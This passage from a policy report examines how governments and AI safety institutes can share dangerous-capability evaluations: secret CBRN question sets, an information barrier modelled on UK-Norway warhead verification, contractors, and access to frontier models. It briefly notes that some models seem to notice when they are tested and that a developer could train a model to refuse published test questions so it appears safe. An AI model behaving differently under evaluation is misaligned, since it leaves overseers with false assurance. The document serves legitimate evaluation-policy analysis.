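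The network could run a CBRN exercise without anyone revealing a question. Each institute would test the same downloadable models on its own private questions, and they would compare only the resulting rankings. Two institutes would rank four models in the same order by chance only one time in 24. Agreement would be weaker evidence than this suggests, because a generally more capable model tends to do better on any test. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would give both institutes a reason to look for a fault in their questions or grading.

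The members would first have to want this. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) calls the network a loose channel "not designed for political action" and proposes strengthening it so members can share information about threats during a crisis.

### Questions with the secrets removed

The NNSA's indicator list for nuclear conversations is an example of an extract. An extract could also be a set of test questions or a threat model. Someone with secret knowledge writes the extract, reviewers remove what they cannot release, and the recipient can use the rest on ordinary computers.

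*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian institute published through Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends withholding CBRN and cyber question sets from the public. Testers should instead explain how they made and validated the questions, and perhaps add invented examples. They could show the real questions to vetted recipients who need them.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of sharing for biology tests. The public would get the main findings, the general method and a sample question with details such as the name of the virus removed. Trusted networks, including government agencies, would also get detailed methods and most threat models. Only those responsible for a model's safety would learn its specific weaknesses. The forum represents the companies whose models are tested, so its members also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Even so,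 a friendly country's AI institute would get much more under this scheme than most institutes get now.

People disagree about whether the international network can be trusted with sensitive testing information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, puts detailed testing methods in a "gray area" to be decided case by case. She would not share results on unreleased models with the whole network, though Britain or the US might share them with individual allies. The Canadian institute, by contrast, counts the network's members among those who could securely receive methods for breaking a model's safeguards.

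A recipient has to trust that the reviewers left in enough to be useful. Reviewers can release only the questions that reveal least, which may also be the easiest. A model might correctly answer 90% of 40 released questions but only 30% of the 160 that stayed secret. The holder could run several older models on both sets and publish all the scores. If models that do well on the released questions also do well on the secret ones, the released set is a reasonable substitute, at least until models can answer nearly all of it.

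Experts can also work without secrets from the start. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has a working group on biological tests that uses only public information and forbids participants to disclose anything confidential (NTI, 2026). This makes it easy to join without a clearance, but the group cannot warn anyone about a route to a weapon that only defence ministries know. It also won't evaluate individual models.

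### When shared tests leak

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data, allowing the model to answer from memory. Testers sometimes add a "canary string", a distinctive code that helps them find out whether a model has seen the test. The Canadian institute considers such measures insufficient, partly because developers can generate new training questions from the published ones. It concludes that testers have to withhold a large share of their questions.

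Withheld questions also help testers detect whether a model has been trained on the published ones. If it scores 85% on published questions and 60% on equally difficult secret ones, it probably has. In a dangerous-capability test, that training would make the model look more dangerous than it is. But a developer could also train a model to refuse the published questions, which would make it look safe even though it still answers similar ones.

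Leaks to attackers are worse, because a capable model might now answer a leaked question for them. Thurnherr adds that leaked elicitation methods could help attackers get dangerous answers out of a model, and that leaked results could point them towards approaches they hadn't considered.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of ten institutes had a 2% chance of leaking a test in any year. The chance of at least one leak would be 18% in the first year (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 45% over three years. A holder that trusts every member of the network might therefore still refuse to give them all a copy.

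The harm from a leak depends on the test. An attacker would learn little from a leaked cyber challenge, and it is easy to replace, so institutes could share most of these challenges with each other, though not with the public. A question that reveals an unknown route to a chemical weapon remains dangerous for years. The holder should share it with very few people, but at least one of them should be an outside expert who can check the answer key.

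### Lending specialists

Specialists can explain things that nobody has written down. The 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes provided for what UK AISI calls "expert talent transfers". Such exchanges could work in either direction. A Korean engineer who spends six months in London could learn to build a cyber range without seeing many secrets, and a British chemist could spend a week in Seoul reviewing the Korean institute's threat model.

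On a cleared secondment, the visitor works with the host's secrets, so she can learn much more but can share less with her colleagues afterwards. She may return knowing that a certain kind of answer is dangerous, but secrecy rules forbid her to tell them why. They would have to trust her judgement, and would lose it if she changed jobs. Her institute also has to trust that the hosts showed her representative work.

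Britain and Norway have tested how foreigners can visit a nuclear weapons site without learning its secrets. From 2007, scientists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and several Norwegian laboratories studied how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state was dismantling its warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by the two countries, describes an exercise at a mock weapons site in Norway, in which they swapped roles to reduce the risk of revealing sensitive information. The visitors gave up their phones and watches. Guards escorted them, covers hid sensitive equipment, and the hosts collected and read their notes.

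In December 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors at a real British weapons site. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments' report, says the hosts protected their secrets but described the building so vaguely that the inspectors misunderstood its purpose. The governments concluded that such visits are possible, but that one-off visits are unlikely to be worth much because cautious hosts restrict them too heavily. An AI institute that wants to send someone to an ally's weapons laboratory should probably agree on the rules long before it has a dangerous model to discuss.

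### How an information barrier works

The same project produced a way to confirm a fact about a warhead without seeing inside it. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that reveal which isotopes, or variants of the element, it contains. An inspector could measure these rays to check that a sealed container holds plutonium suitable for weapons. But the full measurement would also reveal the exact mixture of isotopes, which the owner may consider secret.

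The two countries therefore built an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only whether it meets an agreed criterion. A detector records the gamma rays, and software compares them with what the declared material should produce. The device shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is missing or there is too little of it, then deletes the data.

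The first two prototypes looked for cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for the core of the mock weapon. A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. In 2012 the team tried this version on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved the analysis. In 2014 they tested it on internationally recognised reference samples to estimate how often it would be wrong.

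Inspectors can't trust a green light if the owner has rigged the device. Britain and Norway therefore designed the device together from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to replace any part, and they can then dismantle the one removed to look for changes.

Inspectors still may not know whether the object in the container came from a warhead, which specialists call the initialisation problem. During the 2010 exercise, the Norwegians also worried that the hosts could fool the detector. The two governments describe the device as a research tool and say it would be difficult to use in practice. Norway has since shared the lessons with a wider international partnership on disarmament, according to NTI.

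A 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain lets them study the sensitive details directly when they work on verification together (US Department of Energy, 2017).

### The same idea applied to AI

An ally with secret questions could act as an information barrier by testing a model and returning only a score or verdict. Much of the British and Norwegian procedure would also work here. The two institutes could write the testing software together, practise on harmless chemistry and agree on a threshold. The ally would then load its secret questions on its own computer, run the test, report whether the model was above the threshold and delete the answers.

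A downloadable model is easier to identify than a warhead. Each side can compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and check that their hashes match. With a closed model, both sides have to rely on the developer to provide the version that the public will use.

The most important difference is that the questions used to test an AI model are secret. Norway could not look at the warhead, but it knew exactly what the device measured and why that mattered. An institute that sends a model to an ally may know the model well, but it can't see the questions, so joint design can convince it that the software counted correctly but not that the questions were good.

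A model's score also depends on the tester's skill, and some models seem to notice when they are being tested, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whoever measures it. A verdict on a particular bomb design might help someone build a weapon, but learning that a container holds plutonium would not. Reporting a single score for many questions reveals less, though it may not remove the legal problem.

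A score on its own is also hard to interpret. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so it may be no worse than a model that scores 87. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post about published biology and cyber results, criticizes developers for rarely explaining why they consider a model safe despite a strong-looking score. A government that reports only "below the threshold" to an ally explains even less. It could add the number of questions, the margin of error, the scores of human experts and how hard the testers tried, without revealing any of the questions.

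### Checking the holder with known models

The British and Norwegian project distinguishes trust, a belief about someone's intentions, from confidence, which is based on evidence. Germany may trust Britain completely and still be unable to notice a British grader's mistake. To get some evidence, Germany could include models whose results it already knows among those Britain grades, as the plutonium team did with reference samples.

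For example, the German institute could send eight models under code names. One is the new model it wants to assess. The others include an old, weak model, a model that did well when German chemists tested it, and two copies of another model. If the holder's test works, the weak model should score low, the strong one should score high, and the two copies should score about the same as each other.

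This would probably detect mixed-up labels, a broken grader or a tester who is bad at elicitation. It would also expose a holder who never ran the test, since someone guessing "dangerous" or "safe" at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten known models right. Occasional mistakes are harder to catch. A holder who is wrong about one model in ten, at random, would still get ten known models right 35% of the time. The recipient would need to send 22 to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

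Testing known models won't show that the questions omit an important route to a weapon, because every score can look reasonable without it. It also shows little about how well the holder would judge a new model much more capable than those, because a grader who reliably recognises textbook answers may not recognise an original one.

They provide even less protection against a dishonest holder. A holder who wanted to falsify the new model's result but could not tell the eight models apart would have only a one-in-eight chance of picking the right one. But the new model will often be easy to recognise from its file or its answers. The recipient could hide the models by running them on its own computers, but the secret questions would then have to pass through those computers, where the recipient could see them. To keep both the models and the questions hidden, the two sides would need a third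 party they both trust to run the test.

The recipient also needs models whose abilities it knows. In chemistry, its own experts can provide these. For nuclear weapon design, a state without nuclear weapons can be fairly sure only that some old models are weak. A holder that called every model safe would be right about all of those, so the check would miss the most serious mistake, which is calling a dangerous model safe.

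A recipient could train several copies of a model on slightly different facts, see which ones score higher, and gradually work out what the secret questions are about. The holder can make this harder by accepting only a few models and giving only a verdict, but these limits also make the holder's mistakes harder to find.

If the recipient suspects that the holder is hiding something, it would do better to ask a second holder. For example, a German institute that doubts a British verdict on a downloadable model's chemical capabilities could send the same model to France. Two agreeing verdicts would be good evidence only if the British and the French had written their test questions separately, so the German institute should first ask them whether they did.

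## Hiring contractors and relying on model developers

A government that lacks specialists can also hire contractors. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on makers of general-purpose models, is doing this for several of the gravest risks. Contractors can supply much of the science and engineering, but they need access to models to test, and the most capable models belong to a few American companies.

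### What the EU bought

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work to assess these risks, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. It divided the work into six lots. According to *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on EU procurement, the budget was €1.8 million for CBRN risks, €2 million for cyber attacks and €1.8 million for loss of control over AI systems. The other lots, on manipulation, wider social harms and software for testing agents, had budgets of between €1.08 million and €1.2 million each. The winners may have agreed to lower prices.

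Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractor for each of the five risk lots holds workshops with the AI Office to agree on threat models and thresholds. The contractor then adapts public tests, writes new ones that stay private to the Commission, and regularly briefs officials on new models and elicitation techniques. The office can also order red-teaming and uplift studies when it needs them.

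FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the three-year CBRN lot together with SecureBio and SaferAI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the subcontractors as GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN threats, and Equistamp for engineering. The winner of the cyber lot doesn't seem to have made a similar announcement.

The procurement adviser had complained that AI tenders usually go to consultancies that are good at paperwork but know little about the subject. The CBRN lot, however, went to specialists.

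Contractors' work may have legal consequences, because under the AI Act the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The UK institute lacks this power. A developer that stands to lose sales will look for mistakes in the test. The AI Office should set the final threshold itself, even if contractors propose one, because it will have to defend the decision.

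### What €1.8 million pays for

The CBRN budget, spread over three years, comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations. At the UK institute's salaries, this would pay for roughly four to eight people before overheads. That is probably enough to maintain good question sets in biology and chemistry, but uplift studies are expensive.

The UK institute's parent department, DSIT, agreed to pay a company £5 million to recruit volunteers and run the platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people (DSIT, 2025). The EU's whole CBRN lot is worth about a third of that.

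The uplift studies are also short, with an average of 200 people for about four hours each. All 20 together would take about 16,000 hours of volunteers' time, while the laboratory trial alone offered its 153 novices up to 24,480 hours (153 people × 160 hours). Four hours is enough for a volunteer to write a plan with a model's help, but not to learn to keep cells alive. The AI Office can probably afford an occasional short study but not a laboratory trial.

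Britain also spends more than the EU on outside help with cyber tests. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract for research and evaluations, twice the original estimate. That is about 50% more than the EU's budgets for cyber attacks and loss of control combined, and the UK institute has far more staff of its own.

### One supplier for Brussels and Washington

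SecureBio (2026) calls the EU contract its second major government award for biological tests, after one from the American institute, CAISI. SecureBio will fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform.

Sharing a supplier saves money because the EU gets a finished virology test without paying virologists to write another. It also makes results easier to compare. If a model scores 60% in Washington and 45% in Brussels on the same questions, the two offices know to look for a difference in elicitation or grading.

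The disadvantage of using the same test is that both governments may make the same mistake. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in five. Two independent tests with that miss rate would both miss a given dangerous model only 4% of the time (0.2²), but two governments using the same test would both miss it 20% of the time. Agreement between Brussels and Washington would then look like independent confirmation even though both had relied on the same test.

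The Commission's demand for private tests should help, since SecureBio could hardly keep questions private to the EU while selling them to the US government. But the same scientists could still overlook the same route to a weapon in both sets of questions. Someone outside the group should therefore review the threat model, which needn't cost much. Find a Tender, the UK's procurement website, lists offers of about £64,000 for a review of the UK institute's own risk assessment methods, or around 4% of the EU's CBRN budget.

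### What contractors usually don't know

Contractors are most useful for tests based on open science and for the engineering needed to run them. They can also hire former officials. Someone with a background in intelligence or policing, like some of the graders in the study by Nemesys Insights and Amazon, can judge a plot without describing any real investigation.

Former officials still have to keep the secrets they learned in government, and they normally stop receiving new ones. Losing access to new secrets matters less for a retired weapons scientist, whose knowledge of chemistry will stay useful for decades, than for a retired intelligence officer, whose knowledge of a terrorist group may be out of date within a year.

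Hiring people with a current clearance doesn't remove the problem. Governments grant clearances for particular work, and a contractor with a US clearance may not pass American secrets to the EU without the US government's consent. Even unclassified answers may need a licence, because SecureBio is an American organisation subject to US export controls. The tender notice calls for private tests but does not mention classified ones. If the AI Office wanted a classified test, it would probably have to ask a member state with its own weapons scientists, such as France, to write and run it.

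States can buy some intelligence on attackers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence support services*, a tender from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, offers up to €1.4 million over four years for experts to monitor and collect it, partly from open sources. Security companies see attacks on their own customers and can often tell which tools a criminal gang uses. They are less likely to know what a foreign state is planning, which signals agencies can sometimes learn by intercepting its communications. The market for intelligence on chemical and biological plots is probably much smaller, because there are so few plots to observe.

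### Few suppliers and divided loyalties

Many of the people who can assess AI models have also worked for companies that develop them. Nemesys Insights, for example, has worked with Amazon, and the AI Office might ask it to help assess one of Amazon's models. A contractor that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, though that wouldn't make its judgement wrong.

In 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be when developers hire them. It could hold its own contractors to the same standards. The simplest rules would require contractors to disclose their clients and bar anyone who recently helped a developer test a model from assessing that model for the Commission.

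Strict conflict-of-interest rules are harder to apply in a small field. The British cyber contract attracted 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized firms, so cyber testers at least don't seem scarce, but only two companies bid for the contract to recruit volunteers. In the EU, FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy leading the lot on wider social harms had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). If the AI Office excluded every chemist who had ever advised a developer, it might have too few left.

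It would be more practical to accept some conflicts of interest, publish them, and have others check the work. The European Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office on evaluation methods, among other things. Some of them specialise in cyber attacks and could review a sample of the contractors' grading.

After a contract ends, a government whose own staff have only read the contractors' reports won't know why a question was worded as it was or which answers the graders argued about. The AI Office should insist on receiving the answer keys and grading records, and have some of its staff take part in the grading before its three-year contract ends.

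### Who received Mythos, and when

Developers can give governments models, technical advice and their own test results, but not every government gets them at the same time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK institute had already evaluated it, and the British government was the only one outside the US known to have access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times.

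ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* quotes Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, as saying that her agency had not been able to test the model but had gained some insight into how it works by talking to the developers. She later told members of parliament that no EU or national authority had tested it and that the BSI was relying on its British and American counterparts, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*.

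Canada received Mythos on 2 June or shortly before. That day Anthropic added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws with the model. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that the federal government had joined through its Cyber Centre, part of the Canadian signals agency. The centre presumably lost access within two weeks, because WinFuture's *In nur 24 Stunden* (2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had shut off Mythos for all users worldwide to comply with the American order against foreign access.

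The EU waited longest of those that eventually got access to Mythos. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over its type and scope, which the American restrictions made harder. According to Mediafax, one open question was how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while ENISA used the model. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months, about as long as the UK institute estimates it takes for models' cyber abilities to double.

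OpenAI seems to have reached an agreement with the EU sooner. It released its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on a limited basis shortly after Mythos, and by early June it had decided to give the Commission access, according to Chatham House. It also offered access to cyber defenders whose identity it had verified. The UK institute tested the general GPT-5.5, but it is less clear whether the British, Canadian or German agencies received the cyber version.

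Anthropic also has a memorandum with the Australian government. Such a memorandum can settle contacts, confidentiality and the handling of results before a dangerous model appears, which might have saved ENISA some of its five months. But it is unlikely to guarantee access. The UK institute had worked with Anthropic for years and still couldn't get Mythos 5.1 in September.

### Defending a network and testing a model

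Canada's Cyber Centre and the UK institute both had access to Mythos, but for different purposes. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* that access will help the country's defenders understand vulnerabilities and protect government services and critical infrastructure. A defender can use the model to find and repair flaws in her own network without needing to know what an attacker could do with it.

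A tester tries to get the model to carry out an attack in a simulation. She needs a version with few safeguards, a token budget large enough for long attacks, records of what the model did, and the developer's permission to share the results. An agreement that gives defenders access may provide none of this. Access for cyber work may not help with biology, because the model could still refuse questions about pathogens. ENISA's agreement on Mythos therefore may not give FAR.AI's group anything to test.

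Defenders who use a model learn something about its abilities. Anthropic said in June that its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. The flaws were in real software, so in that respect they are better evidence than results from a simulated network. But a government can't tell from the figure how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited, how many false reports the partners had to discard, or how long a skilled person would have needed to find the same flaws.

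Assessing a model takes time even after a state has access to it. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2026 ENISA was still evaluating AI's effect on cyber threats and had not yet included it in its threat rating for the EU. The article also suggests that finding flaws faster may not help defenders much by itself. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

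### Whether a dependent government can judge independently

BetaKit describes Canada as "reliant on the will of a US company" for access. The company or the US government may cut a government off, but dependence could also affect what an institute is willing to say while it has access. If an institute publishes a finding that a new model is much more dangerous than the developer claims, it may receive the next model later or with stricter conditions. The institute could worry about this even if the developer never makes a threat. Outsiders can't tell whether a mild report reflects a safe model or a cautious institute, so even an honest report loses some of its value.

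Plattner, whose agency has mostly had to rely on other people's tests, also thinks the AI industry's voluntary commitments are insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

Shared evidence is still better than none. Without British and American help, the BSI would have known even less about Mythos. The European Commission (2026) cites the UK institute's cyber tests in a policy paper as evidence that models can complete longer and longer tasks without human help, a finding it could use without building its own cyber range.

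A developer's reassurance is less useful the more often its tests miss a danger. If one new model in five is dangerous, and the developer's tests clear 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, a clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%. If the tests instead clear 80% of dangerous models, the chance falls only to about 17%, and the government learns almost nothing from the report. A government can't tell which miss rate is closer to the truth unless it sometimes tests a model itself or asks someone other than the developer to do so.

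An alarming report from a developer is more credible than a reassuring one, because it usually reduces the company's sales. This rule isn't reliable, though, because alarm may also attract customers. BetaKit notes that some critics saw the limited release of Mythos as a way to convince customers that Anthropic's technology is indispensable.

On balance the reply seems right, provided that the government doesn't treat other people's evidence as a reason to stop building its own capacity. Second-hand findings were better than nothing for Germany in April, but it would be in a worse position if it still had nothing else when the next such model appeared.

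Governments can also try to bargain for better terms. Chatham House considers whether a middle power should offer a superpower's AI companies public data or energy in return for models, but warns that this wouldn't guarantee access in a crisis. It prefers that middle powers negotiate together, because developers want their customers' trust and benefit from preventing widespread disruption. The EU's experience only modestly supports this approach. The EU negotiated for 27 countries and has a law that lets it evaluate models, but it still received Mythos about three months after Canada.

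### When the developer is at home

Access should be easier when the developer is a domestic company. The Canadian institute has a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian company, and can deal with it without first worrying about an American export order. The institute could ask Cohere for a version of its model without safeguards and for details of the training data, and could perhaps install a copy on the signals agency's classified computers. If a state had built the model itself, it wouldn't need a company's permission.

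Cohere's engineers can explain how to get the best performance out of their model, but the institute would still need a chemist from Canada's defence laboratories to judge whether an answer about a nerve agent was right. Cohere may be less help with this than a larger American developer, which can afford to employ its own weapons specialists.

Testing a domestic company's model also creates a conflict of interest. A government that wants a national AI company to succeed may be slower to publish a bad result about its model than about Anthropic's. Canada could reduce this temptation by asking a foreign institute to repeat the most important tests. Even a thorough assessment of Cohere's model would not show what an attacker could do to Canadian hospitals with an American model.
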